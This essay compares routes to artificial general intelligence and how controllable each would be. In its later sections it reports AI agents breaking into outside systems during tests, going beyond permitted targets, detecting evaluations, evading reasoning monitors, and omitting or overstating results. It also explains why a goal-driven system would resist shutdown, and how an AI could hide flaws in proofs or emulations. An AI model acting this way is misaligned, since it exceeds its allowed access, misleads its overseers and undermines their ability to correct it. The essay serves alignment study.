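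Builders could still edit an emulation by trial and error, changing some connections and keeping the changes that improve its behaviour. Like other kinds of training, this can leave a hidden goal in place. It also undermines the reason for trusting the emulation, since after enough edits it is no longer the person anyone knew. The builders could switch it off while it ran on their own computers, but they would have to know when to do so.

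### What builders would owe an emulation

An emulation that reproduces the causes of human behaviour might also have human experiences. The neuroscientist and philosopher Anders Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that an emulation could plausibly "have a mind and moral rights". In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, he warned that an emulation might have a life not worth living and be unable to say so. Some philosophers think that only a living brain can be conscious, but if they are wrong, a builder who relied on their view could harm a great many people.

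Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To see what she would do if she were free, the company tricks her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It links unwanted thoughts with fear until the thoughts stop. She experiences about 10 million years at this stage before the first customers can use her.

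Bradley and Saad find ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing, constant surveillance, confinement and the destruction of earlier Emmas. Most of these are also safety measures. Without confinement she might escape, and without deception the company would learn only how she behaves when she knows she is being tested.

The company might reply that Emma's life is good on the whole and that she would otherwise never have existed. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't excuse the theft by having once supported the colleague's pay rise. A pleasant life for the final Emma also doesn't make up for what happened to the ones the company deleted. Self-defence is a weak excuse too, because the company created the danger by creating Emma.

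Consent might justify some of this. Before the scan, when nobody had yet edited her opinions, a volunteer could agree to have her copy tested and reset. But the copy would have to live with the agreement, and might change her mind on the first day. The copy's own consent would mean little if the company had trained her to give it.

Bradley and Saad extend their argument to advanced successors of today's language models, so deep learning may face the same limit, though a logic engine almost certainly doesn't. The case is strongest for an accurate emulation, because it resembles a human being in the ways that seem most relevant to having experiences. Builders who respected an emulated person's rights could make contracts with her and restrain her if she broke the law. They would have to give up most secret tests, forced edits and routine resets, and rely much more on having chosen the right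 person.

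## Why did deep learning get ahead of the four routes?

Deep learning has produced several systems that can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems, while none of the four routes has produced one. The table compares what each approach needs and how far it has got.

| Approach | Built-in architecture | Data | Computation | Human knowledge put in by hand | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
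| Symbolic AI | Formal language and inference engine | Facts and rules | Possible inferences multiply with every step | Nearly all of it: 30 million rules in Cyc | Expert systems; proof checkers that work with neural networks |
| Genetic algorithms | An encoding for the candidates | Scores from test environments | About 10⁴¹ operations to evolve a mind, on Cotra's estimate | The encoding and the fitness function | AlphaEvolve's programs, with a language model writing the mutations |
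| Universal induction | A reference machine | Any stream of observations | Unlimited for the ideal | Almost none | Small games such as Kuhn poker |
| Whole brain emulation | Copied from a brain | Brain scans and recordings of activity | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human brain | Neuroscience, but no facts about the world | A fly model that predicts simple reflexes |
| Deep learning | Layers of units and a training procedure | Text, images, code, ratings and automatic checks | About 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra | Few rules, but vast amounts of human writing | General-purpose models that have proved major theorems |

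Each of the four routes depends on something scarce, such as hand-written rules, impossible amounts of computation, or measurements of a living brain that nobody can yet make. Deep learning needs text and chips. The internet supplied the text, and the video game industry had already paid for much of the chips' development.

### Slopes, text and chips

Deep learning's training method, gradient descent, calculates which way to move every weight, while an evolutionary search gets only one score per candidate. In a network with a billion weights, testing how each one affects the error would mean changing them one at a time and running the network a billion times. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, works backwards from the error through the layers and calculates the effect of a small change in every weight, using about as much computation as three runs.

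Gradient descent requires that a small change in a weight produce a small change in the output. A rule in Cyc either applied or didn't, so gradient descent couldn't adjust it, and people had to find and repair faulty rules themselves. Training by reward shares some of the weakness of evolutionary search, because a long attempt may receive only one score, but a network that has already learned to predict text makes many sensible attempts.

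Text also supplied the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff had typed in. In the sentence "She knocked the glass off the table and it broke", a network that assigns a high probability to "broke" makes a smaller error than one that favours "sang", so training adjusts the weights to make "broke" more likely. If an earlier sentence mentions a thick carpet, "bounced" becomes a better guess. Nobody has to list the exceptions, because writers have described so many accidents and the network needs only probabilities, not a rule that always holds.

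The first large models used this knowledge unreliably. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a test by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The answer amazed the Cyc team at first, but on close reading they found several mistakes, including a statement that the date was touching the object.

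Neural networks also suit the available chips. A graphics chip does the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, which is what multiplying matrices requires. Logic programs jump from rule to rule, which leaves the chip idle until data arrives. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that matrix multiplication used 96.8% of a graphics chip's computing capacity, while logic used 14.7%. In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic part did 19.3% of the arithmetic but took 63.8% of the time.

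Symbolic AI therefore fell behind partly because the available chips happened not to suit it. Wan and colleagues have designed a chip for logical and probabilistic reasoning that runs 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and smaller graphics chips. But if ten rules apply at every step of an inference, each further step multiplies the search by ten, so a program that runs 50 times faster can search less than two steps further in the same time. Better chips would have helped Cyc but would not have removed its main difficulty.

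### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation of deep learning's success is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which predates most of that success. It argues that seventy years of AI research had followed one pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes theirs. The two methods that keep improving with more computation are search and learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers don't like finding that their insights were unnecessary.

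"The Bitter Lesson", by Rich Sutton, takes examples from four fields. In 1997, a program that relied on deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with trained networks.

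"The Bitter Lesson" explains why symbolic AI fell behind, but not why deep learning beat the other general methods. Evolution and Levin's method of running all programs side by side are both kinds of search, and both can use any amount of computation. They lost because they get much less out of each operation than deep learning, which uses the slope of the error to decide how to adjust the network.

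One objection is that deep learning also contains plenty of human design. Sutton concedes that vision networks build in convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. Most language models use the transformer, an architecture researchers designed in 2017. Even in the chess example, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, drew on 700,000 grandmaster games and a large store of endgames (Sublime, 2024, *The AI Race*).

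The objection is weak for architecture, because a transformer's design contains no facts about glass, police or demonstrators, and engineers use much the same design for text, pictures and proteins. It is stronger for data. Sutton wanted agents that can discover as people do, not ones "which contain what we have discovered", but a language model learns mostly from what people have discovered and written down. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero came closer to his ideal because it learned Go only by playing against itself. For the video game StarCraft II, which has far more possible moves, DeepMind's AlphaStar had to start from human games. According to Sublime, AlphaStar could not adapt to maps outside its training, which even beginners do easily.

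Some of the manual work has also come back. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduces a test of the same name, notes that a reasoning model can automate a field if it has enough knowledge of the field and can get exact feedback on its answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. People have to collect the knowledge and build the automatic checks. Both are expensive, but they take much less work than writing Cyc, because people can build a check on the final answer without spelling out how to reach it.

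### Why many researchers expected scaling to fall short

Many AI researchers doubted that larger networks and more data would be enough for AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The report listed long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, and reasoning about causes as weaknesses.

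Just over half of the survey's respondents answered its questions on reasoning, and 61.8% of those thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. It is unclear what they meant by 50%, since there is no agreed way to measure how symbolic a system is. Only 35% of those who answered questions about AI with a body thought that artificial evolution was a promising way to achieve it.

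Critics disagree about what is missing. Marcus and other supporters of neurosymbolic AI want explicit symbols, partly because systems that use them can learn from less data. The article in Scientific American describes a system by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao that answers questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. When Mao used a network only to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, the system reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the examples, and 92% with a hundredth. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Sutton told the journal Nature, which first published the article, that adding a hand-made symbolic part is probably a mistake.

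Others think a system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts what each action would lead to. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI argues that reading or watching videos isn't enough to acquire one, because learning how to act requires acting and seeing what happens. For example, a robot can push a cup to test whether the push makes it fall, whereas a reader has to rely on other people's accounts.

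A third group takes ideas from the study of the mind. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search to find short programs that explain the data, so it combines ideas from three of the older routes. On public tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 13.33% at $0.000035 per task. Together with a neural solver, it scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard.

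### From under 1% to the ceiling

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure what current AI still lacked. Each of its games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers at most seven kinds of action. There are no instructions, so players must work out by experiment what the actions do and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The score for each level depends on the number of moves. A player who needs twice as many as the human baseline gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%.

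In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper described machines that adapt efficiently enough for major innovation as "still well outside our reach". Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning. With the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard one (Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

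In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapter also summarises the conversation when it gets too long. This extra memory affected scores far more than the reasoning effort setting did. Astra scored at least 96.7% with full memory and at most 62.7% without it. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that a test should allow this memory because OpenAI's models train and work with it. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The foundation replies that a real AGI should manage with notes, and that the standard setup treats all companies' models alike.

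These results are strong evidence against the view that networks only retrieve patterns from their training data. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers partly beat its earlier tests by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so it made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the published ones. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the foundation does not call Astra an AGI. Astra was also expensive, at about $340 per game for its 99.9% run, whereas the human players got about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it.

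Progress in mathematics was just as fast. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, and OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This conjecture, from the 1970s, says that any network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems that month, mostly with a single prompt each. The company published solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

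Scaling up text prediction did not produce these abilities by itself. In March, the newest models without reasoning training still did badly on the first ARC-AGI test, from 2019. Developers had to add training that rewards good reasoning and let models use more computation on each answer. Sceptics who said in the survey that scaling current approaches would not be enough may therefore have been right. But the additions came from within deep learning and did not require hand-written knowledge or a copy of the brain.

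Some weaknesses remain. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected that model to do best where a computer can check the answer. This can't fully explain Epoch's result, because training experiments also produce a measurable score. But they are slow and expensive, so a model can't try thousands of ideas as it can in a puzzle.

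Continual learning is also unsolved. Models can now keep useful notes, but playing a game doesn't change their weights, so whatever they leave out of the notes is lost.

### Do code and proof checkers change the answer?

Astra solved the games partly by inventing symbols. For each game, it made up a dense shorthand for its notes on objects, positions and rules. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle fights and predict the guards' patrols. It compared the programs' predictions with what happened. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

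Small teams have had success with the same approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open language model. The agents write and test programs to solve puzzles, and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. They scored 87.22 on the contest leaderboard where AlexNot and its neural partner had scored 31.53. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 75.56 with a single graphics card. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices rather than any single component.

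A language model with a proof checker or a code interpreter is a neurosymbolic system in the ordinary sense, so the critics who wanted symbols have a good case that they were right about what the finished system would include. They also have a point about efficiency, since Wan and colleagues found that systems with a symbolic part consistently beat plain language models of similar size.

This is still the deep learning route to AGI, though. Astra's network learned by gradient descent to write its own shorthand and programs, whereas people wrote Cyc's rules. The tools people supply, such as a programming language or the logic of a proof checker, are small and general. This also fits the bitter lesson, which warns against building in "how we think we think" but not against letting a machine find useful symbols for itself.

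### Goals that nobody wrote

No line of code in a trained model specifies its goal, so developers can specify what they want only as part of training. In the AAAI report's example, a model learns to prefer the answer most like what a wise and peaceful person such as Gandhi might say. That instruction affects the weights, but nobody can inspect the finished model to confirm that it has that aim. The report calls current methods of this kind "extremely brittle".

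Developers can partly inspect a model by testing its behaviour, probing its internal activity for particular patterns, and reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Reading the reasoning is the easiest, but it works only if people can see the text and the text reflects what the model is doing. Marcus noted that Astra seemed harder to monitor in this way than earlier models. The memory that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also consists of reasoning that the foundation's testers can't read.

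In 2026, trained models caused real security incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

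OpenAI then tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but a model may behave better when it detects a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

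OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a less dramatic fault. In two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI greatly reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. It could do this without finding the cause in the weights, but only because a test had revealed the fault.

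## Does the route decide whether the result can be controlled?

Deep learning lets developers fix some faults that they can't explain. The other routes would have different strengths and weaknesses, and the table compares all five on the three parts of control. Only the last row describes systems with anything like general ability. The other rows are extrapolations from small programs, theorems and human beings.

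| Approach | Setting goals | Checking goals | Correcting or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | Programmers write the goal as a formula, which may not mean what they intended. | Anyone can read the formula, but nobody can foresee how millions of rules will interact. | Programmers can edit a faulty rule, unless the system can rewrite its own safeguards. |
| Genetic algorithms | Breeders choose only the score, and selection can produce any goal that scores well. | Breeders can inspect scores and past changes, but an evolved network has no written goal to read. | Breeders can go back to an earlier version or change the score once they notice a fault. |
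| Universal induction | Builders supply a reward, and the agent maximises the signal that delivers it. | The definition states the goal exactly, so people can prove theorems about it. | An agent that understands its off switch may disable it. The safer designs rest on strong assumptions. |
| Whole brain emulation | Builders choose whom to scan, and the copy starts with that person's goals. | People can judge the copy's character, but they can't read its goals from its synapses. | Owners can pause the copy or restore a saved state, though this may wrong a person. |
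| Deep learning | Developers shape goals indirectly, through examples and rewards. | Tests, probes and written reasoning give partial evidence, and a model may recognise a test. | Developers can retrain the model or switch it off if they notice the fault in time. |

The approaches differ least in the last column. On any route, people can stop a program that runs on computers they control, but they first have to know something is wrong. Symbolic AI does best in the first two columns, partly because its systems have stayed narrow. "Keep one metre away from people" is much easier to write as a formula and to check than "act in people's interests".

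### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom thought the route mattered a great deal. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he compared borrowing from the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers. Programmers could succeed that way without understanding what they had built. Those working from mathematical principles would be more likely to understand it, and might prove theorems about how the system would behave as it became more intelligent. He had the same objection to genetic algorithms as to neuromorphic AI, because massive computing power can partly replace insight.

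AIXI complicates this ranking. It is the most mathematical design of all, yet Bostrom concluded that "as best we can tell, it would destroy the world". People can reach that conclusion without building AIXI because its definition is exact. Understanding a design makes its dangers easier to find but does not remove them.

The path Bostrom found most attractive was to make people more capable first, for instance through genetic engineering and better institutions, and then leave them to build the AI. He accepted that this might bring superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science.

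Eth writes that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe of three options because it would be messy like a brain but lack the compassion of a faithful copy. Eth thought Bostrom was at first undecided between emulation and designed AI, and later leaned towards designed AI.

### Where language models fall on Eth's curve

Eth turned this ranking into his J-shaped curve by adding two effects together. Designs get steadily messier as they become more brain-like, which makes it harder to give them the right values. Inherited human values help only when the copy of the brain is nearly complete. With invented scores, a designed AI might get 5 for ease of alignment and 0 for inherited values, a loosely brain-like one 3 and 0, and a faithful emulation 1 and 7. The totals are 5, 3 and 8.

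A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* has a theory of the brain that would explain the dip. In this theory, the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, while innate drives come from a few thousand specialised groups of neurons elsewhere, such as those that track loneliness. Engineers would need only the learning method to build an intelligent machine, so they could copy it and leave out the drives that make people kind.

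Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain between neuromorphic AI and a copy of a particular person. The first human emulation may well be of this generic kind if it combines data from many people.

Language models are harder to place on the J. Their design is only loosely brain-like, and nobody can read a goal from their weights, which puts them near the bottom. But they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that they already contain a rich model of human values and moral reasoning. The commenter calls them "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know".

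However, the curve rises at the end because an emulation would share human motives, and understanding those motives is not enough. Con artists understand what other people value, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why people object to break-ins. Developers of language models do have one advantage that Eth didn't consider in 2017, since they don't have to define fairness from scratch before a model can discuss it. But they can't yet reliably make a model act on the values it can describe, so for now language models belong in the dip.

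### More hardware, less understanding

The supply of computing power can influence which route succeeds. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's argument that builders with more hardware need less understanding, so they are more likely to use brute force. Cheap hardware also helps small projects compete, and he expected such projects to care less about safety. If there is a lot of spare hardware when someone first builds an AGI, the system could improve or multiply very quickly, leaving people less time to respond.

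Eth adds that enough hardware might let someone evolve an AGI. Even if the first programs had roughly human values, mutation and selection could give later ones very different values. But he also sees one benefit in abundant hardware. Emulation probably takes more computation than neuromorphic AI, so a shortage would favour neuromorphic AI, which is the more dangerous of the two.

Evolving a mind from scratch would still take far too much computation, but deep learning fits Bostrom's argument well, because developers used vast amounts of computation to get general abilities without a theory of how the networks produce them. However, following Bostrom's advice to be wary of faster hardware would mean giving up some of its benefits. He suggested that computers were already good enough for most of the ways they help people communicate and deliberate. Kenzi Amodei objects in the reading group's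 summary that people could have made similar judgments throughout history, and that accepting them all would have been a mistake.

### Incentives that every route shares

The opposing view is that the difficulty of control has little to do with the route. In 2008 Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable planning system reasons to preserve itself, protect its goal and gather resources. Bostrom later called these aims instrumental goals, because the system pursues them as a means to something else.

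Suppose a system's goal is to plant as many trees as possible, and it would plant 1,000 if left running. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts, removing that chance raises the expected total by 100 trees, so the system has a reason to prevent the shutdown. It also has a reason to stop its owner from making it plant hedges instead, since it would then plant fewer trees. More land and money would let it plant more trees, so it has a reason to acquire them too. These reasons apply whether programmers wrote the goal, selection produced it or it came from a brain scan.

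This applies to systems that plan towards results in the world. A proof checker makes no such plans, and an agent like BoMAI would maximise only the reward in its current episode. Emulated people would have the same incentives as living people, most of whom don't commit burglary even when they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The route can therefore affect how strongly a system follows these incentives. Commercial pressure reduces the differences between routes, since customers will pay for agents that pursue long tasks and get past obstacles, whichever route produced them.

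Every route also needs the right goal. Developers can specify the wrong one through a wrong formula in symbolic AI, a careless fitness score in a genetic algorithm or a badly chosen reward in a system based on universal induction. Whole brain emulation avoids having to specify human values, but its builders have to choose the right person and copy that person accurately.

Real systems also mix the routes, as AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof do. To judge how controllable such a system is, it helps to know which of its parts can affect the world. AlphaProof's network is as unreadable as other networks, but it can only submit proofs, which a small checker accepts or rejects. If someone gave the same network a web browser and a bank account, the checker would no longer limit the harm it could do, even though the network's origin would be the same.

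The choice of route affects how much builders can learn about a system's goals. But a capable agent with the wrong goal has much the same reasons to resist correction, whichever route produced it.

### Speeding up the safer technology

If one route is safer, people could try to make it succeed first. This is an example of differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002).

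Eth recommends speeding up safeguards rather than trying to slow down risky technologies. Far fewer people work on safeguards, so each new person makes a bigger difference. If 1,000 people work on a risky technology and 20 on its safeguard, adding one researcher to the safeguard increases its workforce by 5%, while removing one from the risky technology reduces its workforce by only 0.1%. Calls to slow down also meet resistance from people with money at stake, and if only the most careful developers agree to stop, the less careful ones will carry on.

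Eth's safeguard is safety research for designed AI and nanoscale neural probes for emulation. The probes would record what happens inside living brain cells. He doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without them, because much of a brain's processing takes place within cells and slicing a dead brain can't show that processing in action. Neuromorphic AI could do without such detail, so the probes would help emulation more.

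The probes would still speed up neuromorphic AI somewhat, but Eth thinks they could make it less likely to arrive first. Suppose designed AI would arrive in 2040, neuromorphic AI in 2060 and emulation in 2062. If the probes bring neuromorphic AI forward five years to 2055 and emulation forward eight years to 2054, emulation would arrive before neuromorphic AI, which would still arrive well after designed AI.

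The invented dates also illustrate the plan's weakness. Designed AI arrives first with or without the probes, so overtaking neuromorphic AI matters only if something delays designed AI by more than a decade.

### The second transition

Bostrom's main argument against developing emulation first is that people would then face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and later to designed AI. The brain's architecture limits how capable an emulation can become, so someone would eventually build a more powerful AI from scratch. If designed AI came first and people survived its arrival, emulations would add little risk later.

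The comparison depends on how much emulations would help with the second transition, to designed AI. Suppose designed AI carries a 30% risk of disaster if ordinary people build it, and the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if emulated researchers can reduce the risk from designed AI to below about 22%.

Eth expects that whole brain emulations could help build a safe AI. People could choose to emulate unusually able and ethical researchers, and the emulations might think far faster than anyone alive. They could also give an AI much more human feedback to learn from. If such a team couldn't build a safe AI, he argues, ordinary people would have even less chance.

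*Superintelligence 27* gives further reasons to expect a safer second transition. An AI would have a smaller advantage over emulated overseers than over ordinary people. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without having to race.

Eth concedes that an economy of emulations could be much more competitive than today's, and that firms might treat safeguards as luxuries. His argument from speed is also weaker now. He cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says early ones would be at most about five times faster. At that speed, 20 emulations would do the work of 100 people, at a far higher cost.

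Emulation might give more warning than other routes. *Whole brain emulation*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that researchers will very probably emulate a worm before a human, so society would have some time to prepare. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good, but thinks the work could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. The second condition now looks very hard to meet.

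### Partial copies of a brain

Bostrom thought that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced any emulation. He expected the first emulations to be crude and to yield "a distorted human-ish mind".

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to the field mainly because AI developers could use its partial results. Emulating a person requires accurate models of many parts of the brain, and some, such as a model of how neurons in the cortex learn, could be ready before the rest. A project that solved nearly everything would be very good, but one that got 5% to 95% of the way would do harm, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range. The author doubts that a large project could keep its partial results secret.

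The commenter agrees about projects that aim at a full emulation, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. Smaller studies have already measured the local circuits of the cortex in great detail, so a complete map would tell AI developers little new. But it could help researchers find the groups of neurons behind compassion and other drives. Scientists describe about ten of the few thousand groups in detail each year, and at this rate the work would take centuries. The post's author remains doubtful, partly because many people have justified speeding up AI a little for the sake of safety, with bad results.

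*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how large the spillover would be. It attributes only about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience, mostly because recent advances such as the transformer did not draw on it. Spending $100 million on emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring AGI forward by less than a day. The highest estimate, about four days, allows for the possibility that deep learning stalls and the missing insight comes from the brain.

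These estimates don't refute the case that the research is harmful. They rest largely on how little AI has gained from neuroscience so far, which *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* attributes to neuroscience not having progressed far enough to offer much. A project that came close to emulating a person would be in a very different position. But few projects will get that close soon, and spillover from those that don't is probably small.

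Neither post gives much reason to fund emulation before AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million would bring emulation forward by about nine days and reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by about three in a million. The estimated risk reduction depends on several guesses, but it would still be small if it were ten times larger.

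### Who could still choose a route?

Funders and researchers have largely settled on deep learning for now. Hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI, nearly all of it for deep learning, while emulation probably receives somewhere in the low tens of millions a year. Schons describes emulation research as scattered across academic laboratories.

Brain-inspired AI, the route that Bostrom ranked as least safe, attracts much more money than emulation. In June 2026 the startup Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The $500 million is more than ten times emulation's yearly budget. Flourish wants models that use much less power than today's, and says that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information.

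A company that abandoned deep learning on its own would fall behind competitors that kept using it. Changing the route would take an agreement among the leading companies, or governments able to impose one. A prominent proposal would slow development rather than change the route. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. That would give researchers on other routes more time, but on Schons's forecast a human emulation would still not be ready by then.

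A pause aimed only at language models could also push people towards less safe designs. The commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts that researchers with rival designs will present themselves as allies of the movement for a pause, since they also dislike language models. Many sincerely believe their approach is safer. Governments would find it very hard to police this research, because much of it consists of testing small models and publishing the results. Companies have spent years testing and monitoring language models, but much of that experience might not carry over to a new design.

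### Could advanced AI reopen the other routes?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably make technology develop very rapidly. Such AI might do the work on the other routes that people found too slow or expensive. It would almost certainly come from deep learning, so people would have to decide how far to trust its work before they had a safer system.

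One plan is to have an AI write a general intelligence as a readable program, with proofs that it behaves as specified. Machine-checked proofs suit this plan because a checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. People would still have to supply the specification and world model, as in guaranteed safe AI. If the AI wrote those too, it could make a mistake or hide a flaw in them, and the proofs would still pass. Nobody has shown that a program with a language model's abilities could be short enough for people to understand. Claude's proofs about software libraries cover much simpler properties than this plan would require.

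The other plan is to have the AI run the emulation pipeline, which would probably still take more than a year, during which developers would have to hold back from improving the AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that this would take a global moratorium. It estimates a 10% chance that emulations would be useful enough to justify the wait and, if so, a 10% chance that international politics would allow a moratorium, or 1% overall.

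An emulation would also be much harder to check than a proof, because mistakes in how it learns take a long time to show. An AI that wanted to influence the result could introduce such a mistake deliberately.
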